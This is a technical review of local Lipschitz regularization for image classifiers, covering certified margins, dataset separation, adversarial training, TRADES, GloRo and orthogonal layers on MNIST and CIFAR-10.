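# Local Lipschitz Regularization Near Decision Boundaries: Training Image Classifiers for Clean and Robust Accuracy

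## Margins, Lipschitz constants and what "local" means

An image classifier computes a score, or logit, for each possible class from the pixel values of an image, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. They label ordinary photographs accurately, but someone with access to the network can usually change its prediction by altering a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice. Local Lipschitz regularization is a group of training methods that defend against such alterations. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so the scores of a classifier with a small constant change slowly as the image changes. Forcing the scores to change slowly everywhere gives guarantees that take little compute, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Local methods apply this constraint only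 around the training images, or only close to the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie.

### Adversarial examples and three kinds of accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered images adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Computing this change exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimizer. The search succeeded on every sample they tried for every network they studied. One of those networks misclassified 1.54% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Under random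 noise about fifteen times as large, the network still labeled roughly half of the digits correctly, so testing with random noise reveals little about the worst case.

Researchers mostly measure changes to an image in one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, experimenters often allow ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by that much produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74.

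Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. A defender cares more about the share that it labels correctly under every change within ε, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call astuteness in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Nobody can compute that share for a large network. Even for one image, deciding exactly whether the prediction holds throughout the allowed region is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. Experimenters therefore estimate astuteness from above and below. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under every attack tried, is an upper estimate because a better attack may change more labels. Certified accuracy, the share that it labels correctly with a prediction proved stable within ε, is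 a lower bound because a proof can fail even when the prediction is stable. Certified accuracy has to require correct labels because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate concerns only stability, and a confidently wrong prediction can have a large certified radius.

The standard empirical defence is adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote it as a min-max problem. The goal is to choose the network's parameters to minimize the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can produce, averaged over the training images. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner maximization. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each PGD step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, then pulls the result back to within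 ε of the original image. A single step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

PGD can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient attacks will not do much better, though Mądry and colleagues allow that isolated higher maxima may exist. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against PGD. Brau and colleagues point out that because the inner maximum is only approximate, adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst loss and provides no guarantee of robustness.

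### The margin divided by the constant

A guarantee needs a lower bound on the input margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Linear classifiers and nearest-prototype classifiers, which assign an image to the class of the closest stored example, allow a direct calculation, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). For a deep ReLU network under an ℓ∞ limit, the distance is the solution of a mixed-integer linear program, which Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, judge to need too much computation to solve during training. A Lipschitz constant can provide a lower bound with less computation.

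Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly as class y. Pick another class j, and let d(x) be the logit of y minus the logit of j. If d has Lipschitz constant L, then for any change δ to the image

d(x + δ) ≥ d(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is smaller than d(x)/L, so within that distance class y scores higher than class j. The smallest such ratio over all the other classes gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. If the same L holds for every score difference, that radius is the logit margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) divided by L. For example, an image with a logit margin of 2 and a constant of 4 has a certified radius of 0.5.

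Often the available constant L bounds the ℓ2 change in the whole vector of logits instead of the change in each logit difference. For this case, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that no perturbation δ smaller than the logit margin divided by √2·L can alter the prediction. In the worst case, only two logits change. The correct one drops by L‖δ‖/√2 and its rival rises by the same amount, so the total ℓ2 change is L‖δ‖ but the gap between them shrinks by √2·L‖δ‖. If L instead bounds each logit separately, the correct one can drop by L‖δ‖ while its rival rises by L‖δ‖, and the factor becomes 2. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) use this version in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*. Anyone comparing certificates from two papers has to check which constant each one uses.

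### Why a small constant alone proves nothing

Multiplying every logit by ten preserves the ranking of the classes for every image, so the decision boundary and the input margins do not change. The logit margin and the Lipschitz constant both become ten times as large, so their ratio stays the same. Similarly, dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten cuts the network's Lipschitz constant to a tenth without making the network more robust.

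*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) works out the linear case, which shows the cancellation directly. If w and v are the weight vectors of the predicted class and another class, the ℓ2 distance from an input x to the boundary between them is ⟨w − v, x⟩ / ‖w − v‖. Multiplying both weight vectors by the same positive constant leaves this distance unchanged.

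A large logit margin alone is no better as evidence. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the gap between the logits widens. Fazlyab and colleagues observe that this gap can widen while the boundary stays close to the image, for instance if the logits change rapidly near the boundary.

Measured constants should be read with the same caution. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and colleagues compared an undefended network with one trained adversarially, with a gradient penalty and an extra layer that squashes the logits. The largest gradient norm they observed on test images fell by about a factor of ten, from 13.70 to 1.32, while the median ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example rose by about a factor of six, from 0.09 to 0.56. The distance is the relevant measure of robustness. Some of the drop in gradient norm may only reflect a change in the scale of the logits, which the squashing layer also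 affects.

### Global and local constants

The derivation above assumed a Lipschitz constant valid for all inputs, but used it only between x and x + δ. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem therefore uses local constants, which need to hold only in a ball of radius R around the image. The local constant for each logit difference is its largest gradient norm inside the ball. (The largest gradient norm of a differentiable function on a convex region is its Lipschitz constant, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.) The certificate is the smaller of R and the smallest ratio of a logit difference to its local constant. It cannot exceed R because the constants may not hold outside the ball. One can try many values of R and keep the largest certificate.

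A two-class classifier with a single number x as input shows how much this can matter. Its score, the difference between the two logits, rises with slope 1 for |x| ≤ 1 and with slope 100 beyond that. The score is zero at x = 0, so the decision boundary is there. An input at 0.5 has a score of 0.5, and its true distance from the boundary is also 0.5.

| Region the constant covers | Lipschitz constant | Margin ÷ constant | Certificate |
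|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Ball of radius 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ball of radius 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ball of radius 0.6 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With the right ball, the local certificate equals the true distance, while the global one is a hundred times too small because of the steep stretch beyond 1. That stretch does not make the input at 0.5 any easier to attack, since the boundary lies in the other direction. A ball wide enough to reach the steep stretch would make the local certificate far too small as well. A large global constant therefore does not prove that adversarial examples exist nearby.

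The steep part can also lie right on the boundary. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training points from different classes and a classifier that splits the space midway between them. The output jumps at the dividing plane, so there is no finite global Lipschitz constant, but around each point the output does not change within a radius of half the distance between them. Hein and Andriushchenko similarly think of an ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions in between. This is compatible with the warning from Fazlyab and colleagues about rapid change near the boundary, because what matters is how far from the images the steep part begins.

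The size of the gain varies on real networks. Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and computed both certificates on test images. The global certificate was worse in every setting they tried. It averaged 0.69 times the local one on MNIST without regularization and 0.13 times on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each source of slack contributed for a network without regularization. Their computed bound made the certificate 39.9 times smaller than the exact global constant would have. Replacing the exact global constant with the exact local one would enlarge the certificate by a further factor of only 1.13, and the nearest adversarial example they could find was still 1.82 times farther away than the local certificate guaranteed. These figures are rough, because the largest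 gradients found in a search were used in place of the exact constants. Still, nearly all the loss for that network came from the crude way the calculation combines the constants of the separate layers, and very little came from covering the whole input space. Some of the advantage that Hein and Andriushchenko measured may likewise come from a tighter calculation rather than from the smaller region.

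A certificate also requires a sound bound, meaning a value provably no smaller than the true constant. The largest gradient among sampled points cannot exceed the true constant and is usually below it. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network of Finlay and colleagues, the largest sampled value was the 13.70 given above. The product of the layers' norms is a sound bound, but it ranged from 10¹² to 10²³ across the networks they considered. The true constant lies between the sampled value and the product, and finding sound local bounds in that range is a separate research problem.

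### Three meanings of "local"

Papers on this subject use "local" for three different restrictions, sometimes in the same argument. The most common is a restriction to the region around each training input. Yang and colleagues call a classifier L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around an image if moving to any input within distance r changes each score by at most L times the distance moved. Penalties of this kind often cover a smaller region than the definition does. For example, Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz regularization takes the squared norm of the gradient difference between each pair of logits and averages it over the training images. It acts on the slope at the image itself, so the radius is in effect zero. A network could keep this penalty low by being flat very close to each training image, even if its scores changed steeply just beyond that.

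In a second use, "local" means near the decision boundary. Penalizing change only there avoids unnecessary constraints, since an image far from the boundary is safe at the given ε even if the scores around it change fairly fast. To do this, a training method has to locate the boundary, for example by moving images towards it with an attack, or else give more weight to images with small input margins. The boundary shifts with every update of the network, so the method has to repeat this throughout training.

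The third restriction counts only output changes in the direction between two classes, wherever the input lies. Adding the same rapidly varying function to every logit gives each one a huge Lipschitz constant but leaves the differences between logits, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. The Lipschitz constant of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate constants and can be far smaller. Fazlyab and colleagues use this by bounding each logit difference over all inputs, so their method is local in direction but global in location. Penalizing the gradient of the loss is also directional. Finlay and colleagues note that it controls the logits along only one direction, the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, and so takes little computation because the loss is a single number.

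A guarantee needs a sound bound on the Lipschitz constant of every logit difference throughout a ball around the test image. A bound for the whole logit vector also works, but it introduces a factor of √2. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores behave at or beyond the decision boundary, because a valid certificate extends no further than the boundary. A penalty, by contrast, lowers average slopes at or near the training images. This may well make the constants around new images smaller and the certificates larger, but claiming a radius for a test image still requires computing a sound bound for that image.

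## Checking whether a dataset allows both accuracies

Some datasets rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose two images with different labels differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, and a classifier can give it only one label. An attacker can therefore make the classifier mislabel at least one of the two originals by moving it to the midpoint. It is worth checking how often such pairs occur at the intended ε before choosing a training method.

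### Measuring the distance between classes

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. To check image datasets for this property, they used exact nearest-neighbour search to measure the ℓ∞ distance from every training image, and then from every test image, to the closest training image with a different label. A dataset passes if the smallest distance is greater than 2ε. They tested MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes).

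| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest train–train distance | Smallest test–train distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass this check. The distance between the closest training images from different classes is 1.5 times 2ε on SVHN, 3.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 18 times on Restricted ImageNet.

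The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few training images. One SVHN image appears twice, labeled once as a one and once as a five, and another pair is unusually close because one of its labels is clearly wrong. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN images. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three photographs that each appear twice, labeled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. A duplicate with two labels has a separation of zero, so both datasets would otherwise have failed. Since a single labeling error can determine the minimum separation, someone checking a new dataset should also count the images that have a differently labeled neighbour within 2ε. That count gives an upper bound on the accuracy lost to these conflicts.

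### From separation to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues prove that if a distribution is r-separated, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is also robust up to radius r. Let Xᵢ be the set of all possible images of class i, and give class i the score

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ) / r,

where dist is the distance from x to the nearest member of the set. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. (Reversing the signs turns these scores into ordinary logits.)

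Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For any two inputs x and x′, the triangle inequality gives dist(x, Xᵢ) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + dist(x′, Xᵢ), and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. The two distances therefore differ by at most ‖x − x′‖, and dividing by r bounds the change in each score by ‖x − x′‖/r.

The score for the correct class is also far below the others at every real image. An image x of class y belongs to X_y, so its score for y is 0. It is at least 2r from every other class, so all its other scores are at least 2.

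The margin bound from the previous section gives the radius. The margin is at least 2 and each score has Lipschitz constant 1/r, so the difference between two scores has constant at most 2/r. The prediction therefore cannot change while x moves by less than 2/(2/r) = r. At a distance of exactly r, the scores can tie.

For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance of 0.212 gives r = 0.106, so 1/r is about 9.4. An attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.031 can move each score by at most 0.29. The gap between the scores is at least 2 before the attack, so it stays above 1.4.

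The theorem covers local Lipschitz constants, but the constructed scores also have a small global constant because the triangle inequality holds for all inputs. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-class version that is Lipschitz everywhere. Separation alone is therefore no reason to prefer a local constraint to a global one.

### Samples and the distributions behind them

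The sets in the proof contain every image that could occur, but the distances were measured on a finite sample. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance but not increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible.

Experiments with human judges suggest that the classes are closer together than the samples are. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) presents altered MNIST images that are within the norm bound of adversarially trained and even certified models, but people label them differently from the models. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard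 collection of attacks. People also failed to classify much of the attacked data that this network got wrong, so an attack within the norm bound can apparently make an image unrecognizable.

A distribution with an unavoidable trade-off can also pass the check, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs one. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Each of these d features barely predicts y on its own, but if η is at least 3/√d, the sign of their average matches y more than 99% of the time.

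An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that their average gives the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the strong feature with such a small change, but a classifier that relies on that feature alone is right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is correct with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. This trade-off is a property of the distribution, so more data does not help.

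Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated. Its classes overlap because the strong feature is noisy and normal distributions have unlimited range. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic for real images, which are separated. But a finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would look separated too. With d = 1,000 and η = 3/√d, 2ε is about 0.38, yet in a sample of 50,000, every pair with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest of the 1,000 feature differences, so it is large even when the classes overlap heavily. This does not show that CIFAR-10 resembles the example, but the measured distances cannot rule it out.

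*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects instead to the attack itself. Suppose an input of class +1 has a strong feature of −1. When the attacker moves a weak feature from η to −η, both features point to class −1, so the altered input does not meet that paper's definition of an adversarial example.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that ambiguous labels limit certified accuracy. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. Requiring each label to hold throughout a ball of radius ε blurs the class distributions, which can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation to approximate the distributions from samples and calculated that no classifier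 can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The best result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023.

This ceiling is doubtful. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the balls around their images do not meet, and the blurring creates no overlap. The limit then depends on overlap in the estimated distributions, which kernel density estimation can create by spreading each training image over its surroundings. The 73.71% robust accuracy reported above is also higher than the ceiling, even though AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 conventionally use ε = 8/255, four times the value used for the ceiling. Robust accuracy is only an upper estimate, but for the ceiling to hold, AutoAttack would have to fail to find existing adversarial examples for more than 6% of the test images. Zhang and Sun's point about the labels is stronger. In CIFAR-10H, a relabeled version of the data, human annotators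 disagreed on over a third of the images, which a distance check that uses one label per image cannot detect.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still disagree about the trade-off. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it fundamental and relies on exact results for linear settings. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside one special case, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a constant amount even with unlimited data. Normal distributions overlap, so this proof does not cover separated classes either. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the models are too simple, in which case a richer class of models could avoid the loss.

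### Whether training can find the classifier

Even when classes are separated, training has to find a robust classifier from a limited number of images. Yang and colleagues gave the training procedure access to the test set to show that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. The networks therefore have enough capacity to fit those images robustly, but this result does not show that they could label new ones.

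Another of their experiments shows the same limitation. When they assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the smallest train–train distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice 2ε. MNIST with random labels also passed, with a smallest distance of 0.231 and a threshold of 0.2. Nobody can predict random labels for new images, so a dataset can pass the check even when there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues emphasize that the minimum fell, which shows that real labels separate the images better than random ones. But the mean distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. It also helps to measure whether nearby images share a label, and *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds a clustering measure and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier to do this.

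Li and colleagues proved that a network can need far more parameters to generalize robustly than to fit its training images robustly. For N separated training points with d input values each, a network with roughly N·d parameters can achieve zero robust training error, but low robust test error can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a hyperplane separates the classes.

Their construction starts with a grid of points on the plane and shifts each point slightly to one side or the other. The side determines the class, so the plane classifies every point correctly. But an attacker can undo the shifts, so a robust classifier has to represent the pattern of sides across the whole grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension d, and a network of moderate size cannot represent every pattern. Real image classes probably don't follow arbitrary patterns,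 so this worst-case result does not predict the network size needed for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also show that if the data lie on a suitable surface of much lower dimension k, the required size is roughly exponential in k instead of d.

Yang and colleagues' results on MNIST, an easy dataset, are consistent with limited network capacity causing the loss of clean accuracy. They tested two networks with TRADES, a method that adds a penalty, weighted by β, for output changes within ε of each training image. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 97.54% with TRADES at β = 6 and 99.20% with natural training (ordinary training on unaltered images). The larger network lost no clean accuracy, scoring 99.59% with TRADES and 99.51% with natural training, and TRADES raised its robust accuracy from 86.01% to 98.73%.

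Reaching both accuracies also depends on the number of training images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies a model in which each class follows a normal distribution. A single example is enough for good clean accuracy in this model, but ℓ∞ robustness requires significantly more. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) finds a gap between clean and robust accuracy even when the classes don't overlap. For some distributions that a linear classifier can separate with robustness radius r, any algorithm trained on n examples has an expected robust error of at least order d/n, where d is the dimension of the data, while the clean error of a standard maximum-margin classifier falls as 1/n.

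If a linear classifier can leave an extra margin γ beyond r, the dependence on dimension disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust error, with this margin and data of a fixed diameter, falls in proportion to 1/(γ²n). The wide separation of CIFAR-10 looks encouraging but does not establish that any linear classifier has such a margin, because it is measured only between neighbouring images.

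### Estimating local constants of trained networks

Yang and colleagues also measured how quickly the scores of trained networks change around test images. For each test image x, they searched for the image x′ within ε that maximizes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where the ℓ1 norm in the numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores. The search works like PGD: it takes ten steps of size ε/5, each in the direction that raises this ratio. They averaged the results over the images.

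These estimates are useful only for comparing networks with each other, not with the value of 9.4 calculated above. Like the sampled gradients in the previous section, each estimate is only a lower bound, and the average can hide individual images with very steep scores. The ℓ1 norm has the opposite effect, because with ten classes it can make the ratio up to ten times as large as the per-score constant in the theorem. The theorem also assumes a gap of at least 2 between the scores, while a trained network can have gaps of any size.

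On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues compared natural training with several other methods at ε = 0.031. Gradient regularization penalizes the squared norm of the loss gradient at each training image. The two gap columns show training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Estimated constant | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
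| Natural training | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 | 14.80 | 44.60 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 22.42 | 14.23 | 47.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Robust accuracy is measured against a ten-step PGD attack. A stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn lowered the nonzero robust accuracies by 1.4 to 2.5 points without changing their order. All the methods in the table that gained robustness lost 8 to 13 points of clean accuracy, while a penalty that makes the loss more linear kept 91.44% clean accuracy but reached only 22.05% robust accuracy.

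Natural training produced by far the highest Lipschitz constant and no robustness. Among the other methods, the constant predicts robust accuracy poorly. Gradient regularization and TRADES with β = 1 have nearly equal constants, yet TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has higher robust accuracy than gradient regularization (79.90% versus 62.14%) despite a higher constant (2,145 versus 887).

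A low Lipschitz constant is not enough for robustness, because shrinking all the scores lowers both the constant and the margins. Yang and colleagues did not report margins, so their results do not confirm that this happened with gradient regularization. The way they measured the constant may also contribute, because the ℓ1 norm includes changes common to all scores, which do not affect the prediction, and the search may have underestimated the constant more for some networks than for others.

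Adding the robust gap back to robust test accuracy gives robust accuracy on the training images, which was 93.45% for adversarial training and only 25.26% for gradient regularization. Gradient regularization therefore failed to make the network robust even on the images used to train it. UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, a blog post about the study, suggests that underfitting may explain the method's low training accuracy. Adversarial training did make the network robust on the training images, but more than half of that robust accuracy was lost on the test images.

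### Reducing the gap with dropout

Yang and colleagues then tested whether dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, would help, and on SVHN it did. For TRADES with β = 3, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, and the estimated Lipschitz constant fell from 10.15 to 4.99. Natural training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy, so TRADES still trailed it by about 2.6 points.

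Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, and its effect depended on the training method. With dropout, the robust accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, its clean accuracy hardly changed, and its estimated local Lipschitz constant fell to 8.13. The gap between its robust accuracy on training and test images narrowed by 16 points, but only about 4 of those came from higher test accuracy, and the other 12 came from lower training accuracy. For adversarial training, dropout narrowed this gap by 6 points, but robust test accuracy fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%, and the estimated constant rose from 26.23 to 31.59.

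## Global Lipschitz constraints and the accuracy they cost

A bound on the global Lipschitz constant takes one calculation after training and then holds for every image, so certifying a new image requires only its logits. A local method takes more work, so it has to improve on this baseline to be worthwhile. Critics of global methods usually point to their low accuracy. Those from 2021 and 2022 label roughly 72% to 79% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 94% for the naturally trained network in the previous section. Researchers disagree about whether the constraint or the training loss causes this gap. If the constraint does, relaxing it away from the images should help, but if the loss does, a better loss should help global methods too.

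### Multiplying the norms of the layers

If one layer can enlarge a change by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 2, the two together can enlarge it by at most a factor of 6. The product of the layers' constants is therefore a sound bound for the whole network:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's matrix can stretch a vector. A convolution is a linear map, so it has a spectral norm too. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so it doesn't change the product.

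Power iteration estimates the spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix W without a full matrix decomposition. It starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round strengthens the part of v that lies in the direction W stretches most, so the length of Wv approaches ‖W‖. The weights change little between training steps, so each step can start from the previous v and run only a few rounds.

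Power iteration approaches the norm ‖W‖ from below, because the length of Wv never exceeds ‖W‖ for a unit vector v. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and certificates that are too large. They recommend bounding the norm from above, for example with Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector.

Even with exact norms, the product of the layer norms is usually too large, because a change can grow that much only if each layer's output change points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer multiplies the second by 10 and leaves the first unchanged. Both have norm 10 and the product is 100, but no change grows more than tenfold across the two layers. Each further pair of this kind multiplies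 the overestimate by another factor of 10.

Layers can also cancel each other. Liang and Huang, in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. For example, suppose two units in the first layer each compute M·x, and the second layer subtracts one unit from the other and multiplies the result by M. Both layers have norm √2·M, but the output is always zero.

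This looseness accounts for much of the size of the products in the first section, which reached 10²³, but nobody had trained those networks to keep the product small. Global methods include the bound in training, through either the loss or the layer design.

### GloRo and its extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put the bound into the loss. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have an additional class meaning "not certified". Let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i, and let j be the class with the highest logit. The additional logit is

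y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all classes i other than j.

The gap between the two logits can shrink by at most (K_i + K_j)ε within distance ε of the input, so the prediction is certified at radius ε if the predicted logit exceeds y_⊥. For example, with logits of 3 and 1 and both constants equal to 2, y_⊥ at ε = 0.25 is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. This is below 3, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.6, y_⊥ is 3.4, which is above 3, so the network outputs "not certified".

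Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, and "not certified" is never the correct label. The loss is therefore higher for any image the network cannot certify, whether because the logit margin is too small or the Lipschitz constants are too large. This discourages unnecessary steepness without a separate penalty. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant modeled on TRADES, which adds to the cross-entropy of the ordinary logits a weighted term for the difference between the outputs with and without the "not certified" class. The variant uses a sound bound on the worst case in place of TRADES's attack, which can miss it.

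GloRo certified 63% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. On CIFAR-10, it reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at a small ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. This is about a twelfth of the maximum ℓ2 norm of a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

Even when the theorem is correct, errors in the code can make a robustness certificate wrong. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

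Leino and colleagues also prove that a global bound can in principle certify as much as a local one. If local constants certify a finite set of images at radius ε, any two of these images with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, by the midpoint argument given earlier. Giving every point in the input space the predicted label of its nearest image creates a decision boundary wherever regions with different labels meet. The new score is the distance to this boundary, positive on one class's side and negative on the other's. This score has slope 1 everywhere, and its absolute value is greater than ε at every image in the set, so a global constant of 1 certifies them all.

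The proof resembles the construction from separated classes in the previous section and has similar limits. It covers only a fixed set of images. As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, training may fail to find such a function, and even if it succeeds, the bound given by the product of norms may be too loose to certify it.

### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

The other way to use the product is to set every factor to 1. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate is the logit margin divided by √2.

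If each layer's norm is merely kept at or below 1, the layer can shrink the gradient during backpropagation but never enlarge it, so the early layers of a deep network receive almost no signal. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) therefore follows earlier work in using layers that preserve the gradient's length. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, and so preserve the length of every vector. ReLU sets negative values to zero and loses their gradients, so these networks often replace it with MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs without discarding any.

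Orthogonal layers also remove much of the looseness described above. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so no layer has a most-stretched direction that could be misaligned with the next layer's.

Brau and colleagues sort methods for obtaining orthogonal weight matrices by where they impose the constraint. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix only brings W close to orthogonality. A parameterization computes an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. This method enforces orthogonality exactly but adds computation to every training step. A third option is to use an optimizer that moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

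Requiring the last layer to be orthogonal reduces accuracy further. Each class has its own row of weights in that layer, and all the rows must stay perpendicular. Turning one row to improve one class forces the others to turn as well, which is a serious restriction with 100 classes. Singla and colleagues require only that each row have length 1, and they adjust the certificate to use the length of the difference between two rows. On CIFAR-100, this raised one network's clean accuracy by 4.80 points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.71 points.

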